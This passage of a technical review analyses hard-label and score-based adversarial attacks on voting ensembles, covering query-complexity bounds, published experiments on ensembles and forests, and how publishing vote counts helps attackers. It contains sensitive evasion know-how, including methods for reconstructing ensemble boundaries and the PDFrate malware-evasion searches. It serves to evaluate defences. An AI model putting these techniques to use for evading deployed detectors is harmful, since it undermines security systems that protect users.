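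Corners also break the assumptions behind both theorems about HopSkipJump. Theorem 2, on the accuracy of the average estimate, requires a score whose gradient changes gradually near the boundary point. The vote count doesn't meet this requirement because it is constant except for jumps. On a single piece, the pivotal member's score meets it if that member is smooth, and the theorem then holds. At a corner, the median switches from one member's score to another's and its gradient changes abruptly, so the theorem doesn't apply.

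A more serious problem is that the conclusion of Theorem 1 is false in the example. According to the theorem, the line from the original to the attacker's point approaches a right angle with the boundary, but no line from the original meets the ensemble's boundary at a right angle. Such lines meet a member's boundary at a right angle only at (1,0), (0,1) and (1.5,1.5). The first two points are inside the region where the ensemble is right, and the third is inside the region where it is wrong. The attack does approach the nearest wrong input, but that input is a corner of the ensemble's boundary, where the line meets each piece at 45 degrees.

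### Trees have boundaries made of steps

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so each piece of its boundary is perpendicular to a coordinate axis. The boundary of a vote among trees is made of such pieces, which meet at corners. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, show that T trees with L leaves each divide the inputs into as many as L^T convex regions of constant label. Ten trees with eight leaves each could produce about a billion regions. An attacker with full access can find the exact distance from an input to the boundary by measuring the distance to every region with a different label and taking the smallest. Yang and colleagues could not run this search on large forests, so they searched only regions near selected training points.

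A hard-label attack can succeed without listing the regions. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a random forest that classified handwritten digits after a first stage had turned every pixel fully black or white. The scikit-learn forest averages the trees' class probabilities, but under the default settings the leaves are nearly pure, so the average is close to a vote fraction. When the first stage used a brightness threshold of 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial images were within an L2 distance of 3 of the originals after 1,000 queries. That version was easy to fool because a small change to a dark pixel was enough for the first stage to turn it white.

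With a threshold of 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries and brought 99% of images within that distance after 25,000. The Boundary Attack still had a median of 5 after 25,000. Chen and colleagues note that "gradient direction" needs another definition for such a model. On a single step, the estimate points along one pixel. Moving that way pushes the pixel further past its threshold. Moving back towards the original image then shrinks the changes to all the other pixels until one of them falls back across a threshold that affects the vote. This probably concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that decide the vote, which would explain why the attack works without a smooth boundary.

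### Whether an intricate boundary costs more queries

Evidence from single networks gives little support to the idea that a boundary with thousands of pieces takes more queries to attack than a simple one. Chen and colleagues attacked a 20-layer ResNet and a more complex 121-layer DenseNet, both trained on CIFAR-10. After 5,000 queries, the median L2 perturbation was 0.21 for the ResNet and 0.18 for the DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the order was reversed, with 0.08 for the ResNet and 0.11 for the DenseNet. They conjecture that the smoothness of the boundary affects the query budget, but they didn't test this separately.

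Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, offer a theoretical answer. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the training method, but not the training sample. After q queries, the attacker must commit to a perturbation for every possible input. The attack succeeds if it causes at least half the errors that a white-box attacker could cause. The query complexity is the smallest q for which the attack succeeds for 99% of training samples.

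The first theorem follows from a counting argument. With two labels, q queries can return at most 2^q combinations of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q plans. Suppose no single plan succeeds against more than a fraction s of the classifiers that training might have produced. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker then needs at least log₂((1 − κ)/s) queries. If s is one in a million and the attacker wants to succeed 99% of the time, the minimum is 20 queries.

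This bound depends on how uncertain the attacker is about which boundary the training produced. Intricacy alone does not raise the bound, because an attacker who has the training data and a deterministic training method can rebuild the classifier and plan the attack without any queries.

Głuch and Urbanke illustrate the difference with two classes of points on two parallel line segments. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, learns a boundary whose shape in one place is little help in predicting its shape elsewhere. They prove that the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training points, though with a stricter success requirement than one half. If the classifier instead learns a straight line, they argue informally that two binary searches can locate two points on it, which determine the whole boundary. This is consistent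 with earlier work on spam filters by Lowd and Meek, who gave efficient algorithms for reverse engineering linear classifiers.

By the same reasoning, an attacker who knows that the ensemble in the example consists of three lines needs about two points on each, so around six binary searches instead of two. A vote among seven linear members has seven times as many unknown parameters as one member, so if the number of queries scaled with the number of unknowns, it would rise roughly sevenfold. It would rise only if the members differed in ways the attacker couldn't predict, since public models with known parameters add no uncertainty.

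Voting might also raise the bound by reducing ordinary errors. For training methods whose mistakes don't concentrate on predictable inputs, Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attack needs at least log(η/(3Cδ)) queries, where δ is the ordinary error rate, η is the error rate a white-box attacker can cause and C measures how concentrated the mistakes are. If five members each have a 10% error rate and err independently, a majority vote lowers δ to about 0.9%. If nothing else changes, this adds between three and four queries (using a base-2 logarithm), too few to offer real protection. Members that share weaknesses are also likely to raise C, which would lower the bound.

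All of these bounds concern a plan for the whole distribution of inputs. HopSkipJump attacks one image and can ignore the boundary everywhere else. For that problem, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, proved a much larger worst-case bound. Suppose the region with the original label is convex, and the attacker wants an L2 perturbation no more than 1 + ε times the smallest possible. In D dimensions, any method may need at least

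((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries. For a digit image with 784 pixels, getting within a factor of two of the minimum could take more than 10⁴⁸. Yet the hard case in their proof is a very plain shape, a ball with one flat slice cut off somewhere on its surface. The attacker needs so many queries because the slice could be in any direction, and a query elsewhere doesn't help to find it.

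If the region with the wrong label is convex instead, Nelson and colleagues give a randomised method that needs on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the same digit image, that is still about 3 × 10¹⁴ queries. Practical attacks need only thousands because they don't guarantee a perturbation near the minimum, and because real boundaries are evidently not the worst case.

With linear members, the wrong region is convex if the ensemble errs only when every member does, and the right region is convex if a single wrong member is enough to make it err. A majority vote generally fits neither case. In the three-member example, (0,2.9) and (2.9,0) both get the right label but their midpoint gets the wrong one, while (1.1,1.1) and (−1,4.1) both get the wrong label and their midpoint gets the right one. Neither region is convex, so neither of these results gives a query count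 for the vote.

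## Measured results against voting ensembles

Few experiments test hard-label attacks on voting ensembles, and most of those combine the vote with another defence, such as adversarial training or a change to the input. Separating the vote's effect from that of the other defence therefore takes some care.

### One network voting on nearby points

Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against region-based classification, in which all the votes come from a single network. For each query, the system draws random points from a small cube around the submitted image, runs the network on every point and returns the most common label. On MNIST handwritten digits, 2,000 queries were enough to get a wrong label for 82% of images with a change of L-infinity size at most 0.3, and for 93% with a change of L2 size at most 3.0. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump did about as well as BPDA, a white-box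 attack adapted to this kind of defence.

Because the points are random, an image near the boundary can get different labels on different queries, which made the binary search unstable. The researchers therefore stopped the search at a relative precision of 0.01, which takes 7 halvings, instead of the usual L2 setting for digit images of about 1/22,000, which takes 15. HopSkipJump still converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary models, which they attributed to the randomness near the boundary.

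A network trained by defensive distillation is a useful comparison because it doesn't vote. HopSkipJump succeeded on 91% of images against it at the same L2 limit and with the same 2,000 queries, so voting gave no visible protection by this measure. The L-infinity results suggest that voting forces the attack to use somewhat more queries, since it reached 86% on the distilled network with 1,000 queries and 82% on the vote with 2,000. But the experiment provides little evidence about members that have learned different boundaries, because all the votes come from one network, which has the same weaknesses at every point it labels.

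### A forest behind a brightness threshold

The trees in a random forest differ more from one another because each one trains on its own random resample of the data. In the forest that Chen and colleagues attacked, each split also considered 28 randomly chosen pixels. But the results are hard to interpret because the first stage turned every pixel black or white before passing it to the forest.

With the brightness threshold at 0.1, we can learn almost nothing about voting from HopSkipJump's high success rate within an L2 distance of 3. Raising all 784 pixels of a black image by just over 0.1 moves it an L2 distance of only about 2.8. A perturbation within the limit could therefore turn the forest's whole input white, leaving no digit for any classifier to recognise.

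The version with a threshold of 0.5 is a fairer test. More than 91% of MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so they must change by at least 0.4 to have any effect, and a distance of 3 allows at most 56 such changes. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries against this forest, compared with 2.46 after only 1,000 against an ordinary convolutional network. The forest was harder to attack than the network, but slightly less accurate than the version with the lower threshold (94.5% on unaltered digits, compared with 96%). However, the first stage discards most small changes before they reach any tree, which could fully explain why the forest was harder to attack.

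### Three adversarially trained networks

Devvrit and colleagues provide the clearest test of a majority vote among separately trained networks. Each ensemble had three members, all trained on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 by one of three methods (PGD, TRADES or MART), which minimise different losses. If all three members disagreed, the ensemble returned one member's label at random. The attacker could change each image by up to 8/255 (about 0.03) in L-infinity norm.

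The researchers ran the hard-label attack RayS on about 2,500 random images to check their white-box attacks. If RayS, which doesn't use gradients, had found more errors than the white-box attacks, which do, the gradients would probably have been misleading. The table shows the percentage of images that kept their correct label.

| Members | RayS, labels only | Strongest white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
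| TRADES, TRADES, TRADES | 62.6% | 54.9% |
| TRADES, TRADES, PGD | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| PGD, MART, TRADES | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The white-box attack changes the image in many small steps. Before each step, it finds the members that still give the correct label, picks the one that assigns that label the lowest probability, and changes the image to fool that member. It stops when the majority is wrong. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell which member is weakest, or even how many are still correct.

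RayS left 5 to 8 percentage points more images correctly labelled than the white-box attack did. Adversarial examples within the limit existed for those extra images, but RayS didn't find them. Testing with RayS alone would have overestimated the ensembles' robustness and missed the differences between them. The three RayS results are practically the same, since the sampling error with 2,500 images is about one percentage point. The white-box results improve as the training methods become more varied.

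It isn't clear whether voting caused any of this gap. Devvrit and colleagues compare single members only under white-box attacks, and RayS might fall equally far short against one adversarially trained network. They also give no query limit alongside the RayS figures, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

### How much the vote added

The same experiments let us separate the effect of voting from that of adversarial training. The baseline, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, fails almost completely at this perturbation size. In *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) measured accuracies between 0.02% and 0.76% for one such network under three gradient-free attacks.

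Adversarial training raises that figure by roughly 50 points, and voting adds another one to three. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong white-box attacks, Devvrit and colleagues found that single networks correctly classified 46.9% of images with PGD training, 54.1% with TRADES and 54.9% with MART. A vote among three TRADES networks reached 54.9%, less than one point more than a single TRADES network. A vote among one network of each kind reached 57.3%, about two and a half points more than its best member.

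Even that small gain depended on the members being different. Replacing one TRADES network with a PGD network made the ensemble more robust, although PGD networks are about seven points weaker on their own. To measure how much the members differed, the researchers compared the directions of perturbations made for each network in a pair. The average cosine was 0.485 for two TRADES networks and 0.20 for a TRADES and a PGD network. As with two flat boundaries, members whose directions differ should be harder to fool together.

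Weak attacks can make the gain from voting look larger than it is. In a first round of five white-box attacks, the three TRADES networks kept at least 57.1% of their labels, an apparent gain of about three points over one network. Stronger attacks removed most of that gain. The researchers also tried all 35 groups of three from seven training methods, and the best group reached 59.8%, compared with 57.6% for its strongest member. Picking the best of 35 results probably overstates the gain a little, but a gain of about two points is in line with the others.

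These results don't measure how many queries an attack needs. An attack might need many more queries against a vote than against a single member and still reach nearly the same success rate, which would matter to a hard-label attacker. Measuring this would require running the same hard-label attack on one member and on the vote, and recording the success rate at each query limit.

### Averaging networks that see different images

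Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) came closer to such a test in *ATHENA*, though the ensemble they attacked averaged its members' probabilities instead of counting votes. Each of its 12 networks was trained on CIFAR-100 images altered by a different transformation, such as rotation, shifting or compression. They ran HopSkipJump on 500 images, using only the ensemble's final label and up to 5,000 queries per image.

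The ensemble greatly slowed the attack. With a small query budget, the average L2 perturbation was about 1.4 times as large as for a single undefended network. The ratio grew with the budget and reached about 16, because the single network's perturbations kept shrinking much faster. For L-infinity, the ratio rose from 1.4 to about 10.

This effect is much larger than any in the CIFAR-10 voting experiments, but the transformations may account for more of it than combining the networks does. HopSkipJump estimates a direction from extremely small changes to the image, and compression or denoising could erase many of those changes before the image reaches a network. A comparison with a single network behind one transformation would help separate the two effects.

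Meng and colleagues also attacked the same ensemble through a substitute network. They submitted between 1,000 and 5,000 ordinary images, trained the substitute on the returned labels, and used a white-box attack on it to make adversarial examples. At an L-infinity size of 0.05, 60.2% of these examples fooled the ensemble on average, compared with 72.2% for the undefended network. This attacker collects the labels once and can then attack any number of images, whereas HopSkipJump uses up to 5,000 queries on each. The test favored the attacker, who knew the architecture and training settings of the original network. Still, an ensemble that makes HopSkipJump inefficient can remain quite easy to fool with a substitute network.

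### Ensembles with secret members

AprilPyone and Kiya proposed voting specifically as a defence against attackers who can only send queries. They divide each image into square blocks and use a secret key to shuffle the pixel values within each block. They train nine ResNet-18 networks, each on images shuffled with its own key. The majority vote decides the label, but users also see the class probabilities from one front-end network.

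The ensemble classified 95.56% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, using blocks of 16 × 16 pixels for the front-end network and 2 × 2 for the other eight. The table gives the success rates of three attacks on 1,000 images, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Square could make up to 2,000 queries per image, while NATTACK evaluated 300 candidates in each of up to 100 rounds.

| System | SPSA | NATTACK | Square |
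|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 100% | 99.64% | 99.19% |
| Nine networks, all with 2 × 2 blocks | 58.33% | 9.21% | 11.32% |
| Nine networks, front end with 16 × 16 blocks | 8.90% | 1.73% | 0.82% |

*Ensemble of Key-Based Models* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021) reports the same accuracy and again an attack success rate below 9%. These numbers look far better than those for adversarial training, but all three attacks normally use output scores. AprilPyone and Kiya didn't run the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump or RayS, so their results don't show how well the ensemble would resist an attack that uses only its final label.

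The results also cast doubt on whether the vote itself stopped the attacks. Changing the front-end network's block size cut SPSA's success rate from 58% to 9%, although that network has only one vote in nine. Most likely, the attacks followed the front end's published probabilities and produced perturbations that fooled it but not the other members. A version with only three members kept between 83.7% and 92.1% accuracy under attack, which is consistent with two unaffected members outvoting the front end. A hard-label attack on the final output would avoid this problem because it follows the boundary of the vote. SPSA succeeded much more often when the front end used the same block size as the other members, which suggests that those members share weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

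Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, hide the task each ensemble member is trained on. For each member, they randomly divide the classes into two groups and train it only to tell those groups apart. One member might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. The ensemble returns the class that best matches all the members' outputs, or abstains if no class matches well enough. An attacker who doesn't know the groups can't easily build a copy of the ensemble.

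Shi and colleagues prove a security guarantee for this design against an attacker who must choose every query before seeing any answers. They assume that no perturbation can reliably flip a member whose groups are unknown. They argue that, with enough members, the answer to a query chosen in advance almost never depends on any single member's vote, so it reveals almost nothing about that member's groups.

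A hard-label attack breaks the condition this argument depends on. Its binary search uses each answer to choose the next query, and it ends at a point where one member's answer changes the output. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that make tens of thousands of such adaptive queries. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used ten rounds of queries to train a small substitute network, then attacked that network with a one-step gradient method. The ensemble held up well when it required close agreement, with abstentions counted as successes for the defence. In their tests, the underlying assumption held less well for the class "frog", because perturbations aimed at it reliably flipped the members for many CIFAR-10 images.

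### Independent tests and recent comparisons

In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin re-tested nine published defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Three of the defences use several networks. ADP averages their outputs, BUZz requires a unanimous vote, and ECOC matches their outputs to a code for each class. The strongest attacker in the study has the original training images, relabels them by querying the defence, trains a substitute model on those labels and attacks the substitute with white-box methods.

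Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy on attacked images by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. Only two defences did better, so at least one of the three multi-network defences must be among the seven. This is evidence against assuming that several networks give strong protection when the attacker sees only labels, though the attack tested used a substitute model rather than a search along the decision boundary.

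Mahmood and colleagues left out HopSkipJump and RayS because earlier work had suggested that such attacks perform poorly against randomised models. That concern is reasonable for some of the defences they tested, but not for ADP, BUZz or ECOC, which don't randomise their inputs at test time. HopSkipJump had also succeeded against the random votes of region-based classification. Their study therefore doesn't show how these ensembles would respond to the attacks that need the least prior knowledge.

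*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) extends the comparisons to security data, testing three ways of combining models that detect intrusions in network traffic. Adversarial examples made on other models succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote, 55% against averaged probabilities and 52% against a model trained to combine the members' outputs. Voting did worst here, whereas Devvrit and colleagues found that it beat summed scores by more than five points. Its advantage over averaging evidently depends on the members and the attack. The intrusion study tests for weaknesses that models share and doesn't run a hard-label attack, so it can't show whether voting raises the number of queries such an attack needs.

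*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests random forests on two security datasets against HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, and Square, which also uses scores. It reports a robustness index, where higher values mean the forest resisted the attack better. On phishing data, the forest scored 0.805 under HopSkipJump and 0.793 under Square. On UNSW-NB15, a collection of network traffic, it scored 0.844 under HopSkipJump but only 0.184 under Square.

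HopSkipJump needs many queries, so it was tested on only 120 samples, compared with 300 for Square, and the values aren't strictly comparable. But the difference in sample size is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Square found many errors that HopSkipJump missed within its query budget, so the forest's high score under the hard-label attack was again no proof of robustness. The near-identical phishing results show that a hard-label attack can sometimes do about as well as one that uses scores. However, a tester who had run only HopSkipJump would have seen two similar values and couldn't have told which one was misleading.

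## What published vote fractions and agreement levels add

The attackers in these experiments saw only the ensemble's label, but some systems also publish how the members voted, as a count, a fraction or a rough level of agreement. A simple way to compare these outputs is by how many values each can take, since an output with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits. With two labels, the label alone carries at most 1 bit. In an ensemble of n members, the number of votes for the first label can be anything from 0 to n, so it carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits.

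| Output (two labels) | 5 members | 100 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Label plus "unanimous" or "split" | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Vote count | 2.6 bits | 6.7 bits | 10 bits |
| Each member's vote | 5 bits | 100 bits | 1,000 bits |

The counting argument of Głuch and Urbanke converts these limits into a minimum number of queries. If each query returns a vote count from n members instead of a label, q queries can return (n + 1)^q combinations of answers instead of 2^q, so the minimum falls by a factor of log₂(n + 1). In the earlier example, an attacker needed at least 20 labels. With vote counts, the minimum is 8 queries for five members and 3 for 100 members.

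An output usually carries far less information than its maximum. Suppose that 95% of an attacker's queries around some image return a 5–0 vote and the other 5% return 4–1, all with the same label. The vote count then carries about 0.29 bits per query on average, well below its maximum of 2.6, and the label carries none. Comparing the maximums, 2.6 bits for the count and 1 for the label, greatly understates the count's relative advantage in this case.

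### Progress that the label hides

The vote count changes when an input crosses any member's decision boundary, even if the ensemble's label stays the same. An attacker who sees the count can therefore tell that a perturbation is starting to work while the label is still correct.

In the three-member example, the original input is (0,0), and the members err when x1 exceeds 1, when x2 exceeds 1, and when x1 + x2 exceeds 3. Moving right from the original changes the vote from 3–0 to 2–1 at (1,0). An attacker who sees only labels sees no change until (3,0), three times as far away. An attacker who sees counts can instead move up from just past (1,0) until the vote changes to 1–2 at (1,1), the nearest input with a wrong majority. Two binary searches, or about 20 queries, are enough to find it.

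That shortcut works because two of the boundaries happen to line up with the axes. A more general method measures where the vote count changes along two neighbouring lines from the original input.

| Change in the vote | On the line through (1, 1.5) | On the line through (1, 1.4) | Boundary through both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 to 2–1 | (0.67, 1) | (0.71, 1) | x2 = 1 |
| 2–1 to 1–2 | (1, 1.5) | (1, 1.4) | x1 = 1 |
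| 1–2 to 0–3 | (1.2, 1.8) | (1.25, 1.75) | x1 + x2 = 3 |

Labels reveal only the middle row. With all three rows, the attacker can calculate that the members' boundaries lie at distances of 1, 1 and 2.12 from the original input. To change the majority vote, the attacker must fool at least two members, so it finds the nearest input that fools each pair. For members 1 and 2, that input is the corner (1,1), where x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, at a distance of 1.41. Either pair that includes member 3 requires a distance of 2.12. Finding the six crossings takes about 60 queries, at ten per search, and the attack does not zigzag. HopSkipJump was still 3% to 4% above the minimum distance after a hundred rounds, even with exact normals.

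Some of this advantage comes from knowing that the boundaries are straight. An attacker who knows this but sees only labels could also reconstruct the three lines, but would first have to find search paths that cross each line at a point where the majority changes. An attacker who sees vote counts can detect every crossing, including those that leave the majority unchanged.

With more pixels, each member's boundary has a unit normal v_i and a distance d_i, and the attacker looks for the shortest perturbation r with v_i · r = d_i for a chosen majority of members. For a photograph, both the equations and the normals are approximate. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, an estimated normal typically has a cosine of 0.41 with the true one, so the attacker has to move about 2.4 times as far to reach the boundary along the estimated normal as along the true one. Curvature adds further error. The attacker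 would therefore have to repeat the calculation from new points.

### The vote fraction is a staircase

The vote fraction is constant between the members' boundaries, which causes problems for attacks that estimate a slope from tiny changes. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of attacks that work without access to a model's internals, describes one such attack, ZO-NGD. It adds a small random change to the image, measures how much the score moves and divides by the size of the change. If the score is a vote fraction, it usually doesn't move. When one member switches its vote, the score moves by 1/n however small the change to the image was, and dividing by a tiny number gives a very large slope.

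*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) points out that random forests and boosted trees are step functions with no gradient. A tree gives the same output throughout each region it defines, so it adds steps to those created by voting. A neural network's internal score, by contrast, varies smoothly even if the system publishes only its vote.

Larger random changes can reach the next step. Suppose the attacker adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The image's movement perpendicular to any flat boundary then also has standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. If a member's flat boundary is a distance D away, that member switches its vote with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds D/σ.

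The table applies this to ensembles whose members all vote correctly at the start and whose boundaries all lie at distance D. "Diverse" members have boundaries with mutually perpendicular normals, so they switch independently.

| Noise, σ | Seven diverse members: count changes | Seven diverse members: label changes | Seven members with the same boundary: both change | 101 diverse members: count changes |
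|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70% | 1.5% | 16% | nearly 100% |
| D/2 | 15% | 0.0009% | 2.3% | 90% |
| D/4 | 0.02% | practically never | 0.003% | 0.3% |

Diversity makes an ensemble harder to fool, but it also makes a published vote count more useful to an attacker. If all members share one boundary, the count changes exactly when the label does, so publishing it adds nothing. With diverse members, the count changes far more often than the label. At σ = D/2 with seven diverse members, about one query in seven changes the count, but only about one in 110,000 changes the label.

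Real ensembles lie between these extremes. Devvrit and colleagues compared perturbation directions for ten pairs of differently trained CIFAR-10 networks and found average cosines of 0.20 to 0.44 under one attack. Two random directions in CIFAR-10's input space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If we treat the perturbations as roughly normal to the members' decision boundaries, moving an image one unit towards one member's boundary brings it 0.2 to 0.4 units closer to another's. The directions to different members' boundaries are therefore partly aligned, which helps an attacker change several votes at once.

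The noise also has to be strong. HopSkipJump reduced the median perturbation for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to about 0.2. With D = 0.2, noise at D/2 changes a typical pixel value by about 25 out of 255. The perturbation to the whole image then has length 5.5, nearly 30 times the distance to the boundary, and real boundaries are unlikely to stay flat over that range. HopSkipJump's own random changes are so small that they would almost never alter a vote if applied to the original image.

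Averaging the vote count over many noisy copies of an image makes it change smoothly instead of in steps, because each member's chance of switching rises gradually as its boundary gets closer. For seven diverse members and noise of D/2, the average number of wrong votes is 0.16 when the boundaries are at distance D and 0.25 when they are at 0.9D. The attacker would need about 190 queries at each of the two points to detect that difference with reasonable confidence, but only about 13 with 101 members. A larger ensemble therefore gives finer steps and a more precise average, provided the added members differ.

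The attacker can also avoid averaging by measuring where the steps are. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced the attack called Opt above. It minimises the distance to the boundary instead of a score, so steps in the output don't stop it. Using only labels, it fooled boosted trees within 30,000 queries. With vote counts, the attacker could measure the distance to the first changed vote, to the second and so on, and reduce each one. Opt finds the first crossing by searching outwards in increments and then refines it by binary search, so tracking each extra vote change takes more queries.

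Another option is random search with large changes. The Square attack recolours a whole square of pixels and keeps the change if it reduces the original label's lead over the next-highest label. If the scores are vote fractions, this lead is the vote margin divided by n. As Mahmood and Rathbun describe it, the attack requires a strict improvement, so it would discard a square that brought several members close to switching without changing any votes. Keeping some of these neutral changes might work better when scores change only in steps, though a poor rule for choosing them would let the search drift.

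### What counts add at the boundary

Vote counts help much less once an attacker is on the ensemble's boundary. Small random changes there can switch the vote of only the member whose own boundary is nearby, so the count changes exactly when the label does and adds no information beyond it.

Vote counts have a modest advantage over labels when the changes are large enough to reach several boundaries. Suppose m boundaries pass through the attacker's point at right angles, and the other members are evenly split. The attacker estimates the direction that increases the number of wrong votes by averaging random changes, each weighted by the output it produced. The estimate from counts is as accurate as it would be for a single flat boundary. A label helps reveal the normal of a member's boundary only when that member's vote decides the outcome, which happens less often as m grows. The attacker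 therefore needs 1.33 times as many labels as counts to reach the same accuracy with three boundaries, and 1.42 times as many with five. The ratio approaches π/2, or about 1.57, as m increases.

The same limit appears when we compare labels with a smooth score. Exact score changes along q random orthogonal directions recover the part of the gradient that lies in those directions, so the estimate's mean squared cosine with the full gradient is q/d. For labels, as given earlier, it is (1 + (2/π)(q − 1))/d. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries therefore give a cosine of about 0.57 with scores and 0.46 with labels, so an attacker already on the boundary loses surprisingly little by seeing only labels.

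The main benefit of counts or scores must therefore be that they let an attacker start at the original image and change it gradually, while hard-label attacks have to find a misclassified image first and work back toward the original. They also show whether a change helped even when the label stays the same.

### Totals, named votes and agreement bands

A total count leaves out which members changed their votes, and this can mislead an attacker who is reconstructing boundaries. In the example, suppose the second line runs through (1.5, 1) instead of (1, 1.4). The first change in the vote is then at (1, 0.67), where member 1 switches. On the line through (1, 1.5), the first change was at (0.67, 1), where member 2 switched. An attacker who assumed that the same member switched both times would draw the boundary x1 + x2 = 1.67, which doesn't exist. Choosing lines close together usually avoids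 this mistake, but it requires extra searches and makes the reconstruction more sensitive to small errors in each crossing.

If the system publishes each member's vote by name, the attacker knows which member's boundary each crossing belongs to. Each query also becomes a hard-label query to every member at once. When the noise crosses several boundaries, a single batch of queries gives a separate estimate of each boundary's normal, while vote totals give only a mixture of the normals. To separate them using totals, the attacker would have to move close to one boundary at a time and run a new batch of queries at each. Named votes also provide training labels for every member, so an attacker could use the same queries to train a copy of each one and build a substitute ensemble.

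Devvrit and colleagues' white-box attack targets the weakest member that is still correct. Named votes show which members are still correct but not which is closest to failing. An attacker could find the closest one with a few binary searches, and would then only need to estimate the normal to that member's decision boundary.

Publishing only a band, such as "unanimous" or "split", may hide little about the vote count. With three members and two labels, the label and band together reveal the exact count, because the four possible outputs correspond to 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 and 0–3. With seven members, the same scheme merges eight counts into four outputs. An attacker starting from a 7–0 vote can see when the first member changes its vote and when the ensemble's label changes, but not when the vote moves from 6–1 to 5–2 or from 5–2 to 4–3.

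An attacker often learns the most from seeing the first member switch its vote. When the vote starts out unanimous, any switch changes the band, so the noise table's percentages for count changes also apply to the band. After that, the band doesn't help the attacker again until the label is about to change. If the ensemble has 101 diverse members, moderate noise nearly always splits the vote, and the band soon gives the attacker almost no information. A band that marks only narrow majorities gives no information at first, but it changes just before the attack succeeds.

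### Score-based and hard-label attacks on the same models

Several benchmarks run hard-label and score-based attacks on the same classifiers, but they test networks that return smooth class probabilities, not vote fractions. *BlackboxBench* (2023) measures the success rates and query counts of 29 attacks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Among the hard-label attacks, CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries for both targeted and untargeted attacks under both perturbation measures. MCG did best among the score-based attacks.

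Both winners also use surrogate models, which the attacker runs locally. A good surrogate gives the attacker a rough idea of the right direction before any queries, so hiding the scores removes only part of the guidance. Among random searches without surrogates, RayS was the best using labels and Square the best using scores. Both change large blocks of pixels at once, so they should work better with vote fractions than attacks that measure tiny differences.

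*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also tests eight models under both types of access, but it measures perturbations in L-infinity for score-based attacks and in L2 for hard-label ones, so its results can't give a ratio between the number of queries each type needs. RSE, a randomised ensemble defence, resisted both types of attack well compared with the other defences. The paper attributes its resistance to the hard-label attacks to its random predictions.

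*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) includes an intermediate level of access, in which the attacker sees only the top label and its probability. This is similar to seeing only the winner's share of the vote, but the probability comes from a single Inception network and can change with every small change to the image, while the winner's share stays fixed until a member changes its vote.

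*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* comes closer to a direct test because it includes attacks on a forest, which is an ensemble. On network traffic, the forest resisted Square, which uses scores, far less well than HopSkipJump, which uses only labels. The phishing data did not show this gap. The network traffic result could mean that forest scores are very useful to an attacker, but the two attacks also search in different ways. A direct test would run one search method twice on the same ensemble, once with labels and once with vote fractions, under the same perturbation measure and query limit.

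### PDFrate, a forest that published its vote

PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, made its vote fractions public. According to *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, it ran as an online service that returned a maliciousness score for any submitted file. The detector is a random forest of 1,000 trees, and the score is the fraction of trees that vote "malicious". It normally flags a file if more than half do.

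Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, used the score to guide an automated search for versions of known malware that PDFrate would accept. They ran a local copy of the detector instead of querying the online service. After each round of random changes, the search favoured versions with lower scores and discarded any that no longer worked according to a separate test. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, attacked the same forest using only its decision to accept or reject a file.

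| | Xu and colleagues | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from PDFrate | fraction of trees voting "malicious" | accept or reject |
| Feedback from the attacker's own test | whether the file still works | how many changes it takes before the file stops working |
| Files that evaded detection | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Detector queries per file | about 960 at most in one search, with up to four rounds of searches | up to 494 for most files, up to 786 for the rest |

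The 960 figure is an upper limit calculated from the search settings, which allowed 48 versions in each of 20 generations. Searches could stop early, and later ones reused changes that had worked on other files, so the limit is a poor guide to how many versions a typical search tried.

Xu and colleagues expected that hiding the score would make their search much harder and perhaps infeasible. Dang and colleagues built their own score instead. They applied random changes in sequence and counted how many it took for PDFrate to accept the file and how many for the file to stop working. The attack succeeded if acceptance came first. Otherwise, the gap between the two counts showed how close they were, and they continued from the most promising sequences. Binary search kept the number of queries low. The number of steps to a change of label serves the same purpose as the distance to the boundary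 in an image attack.

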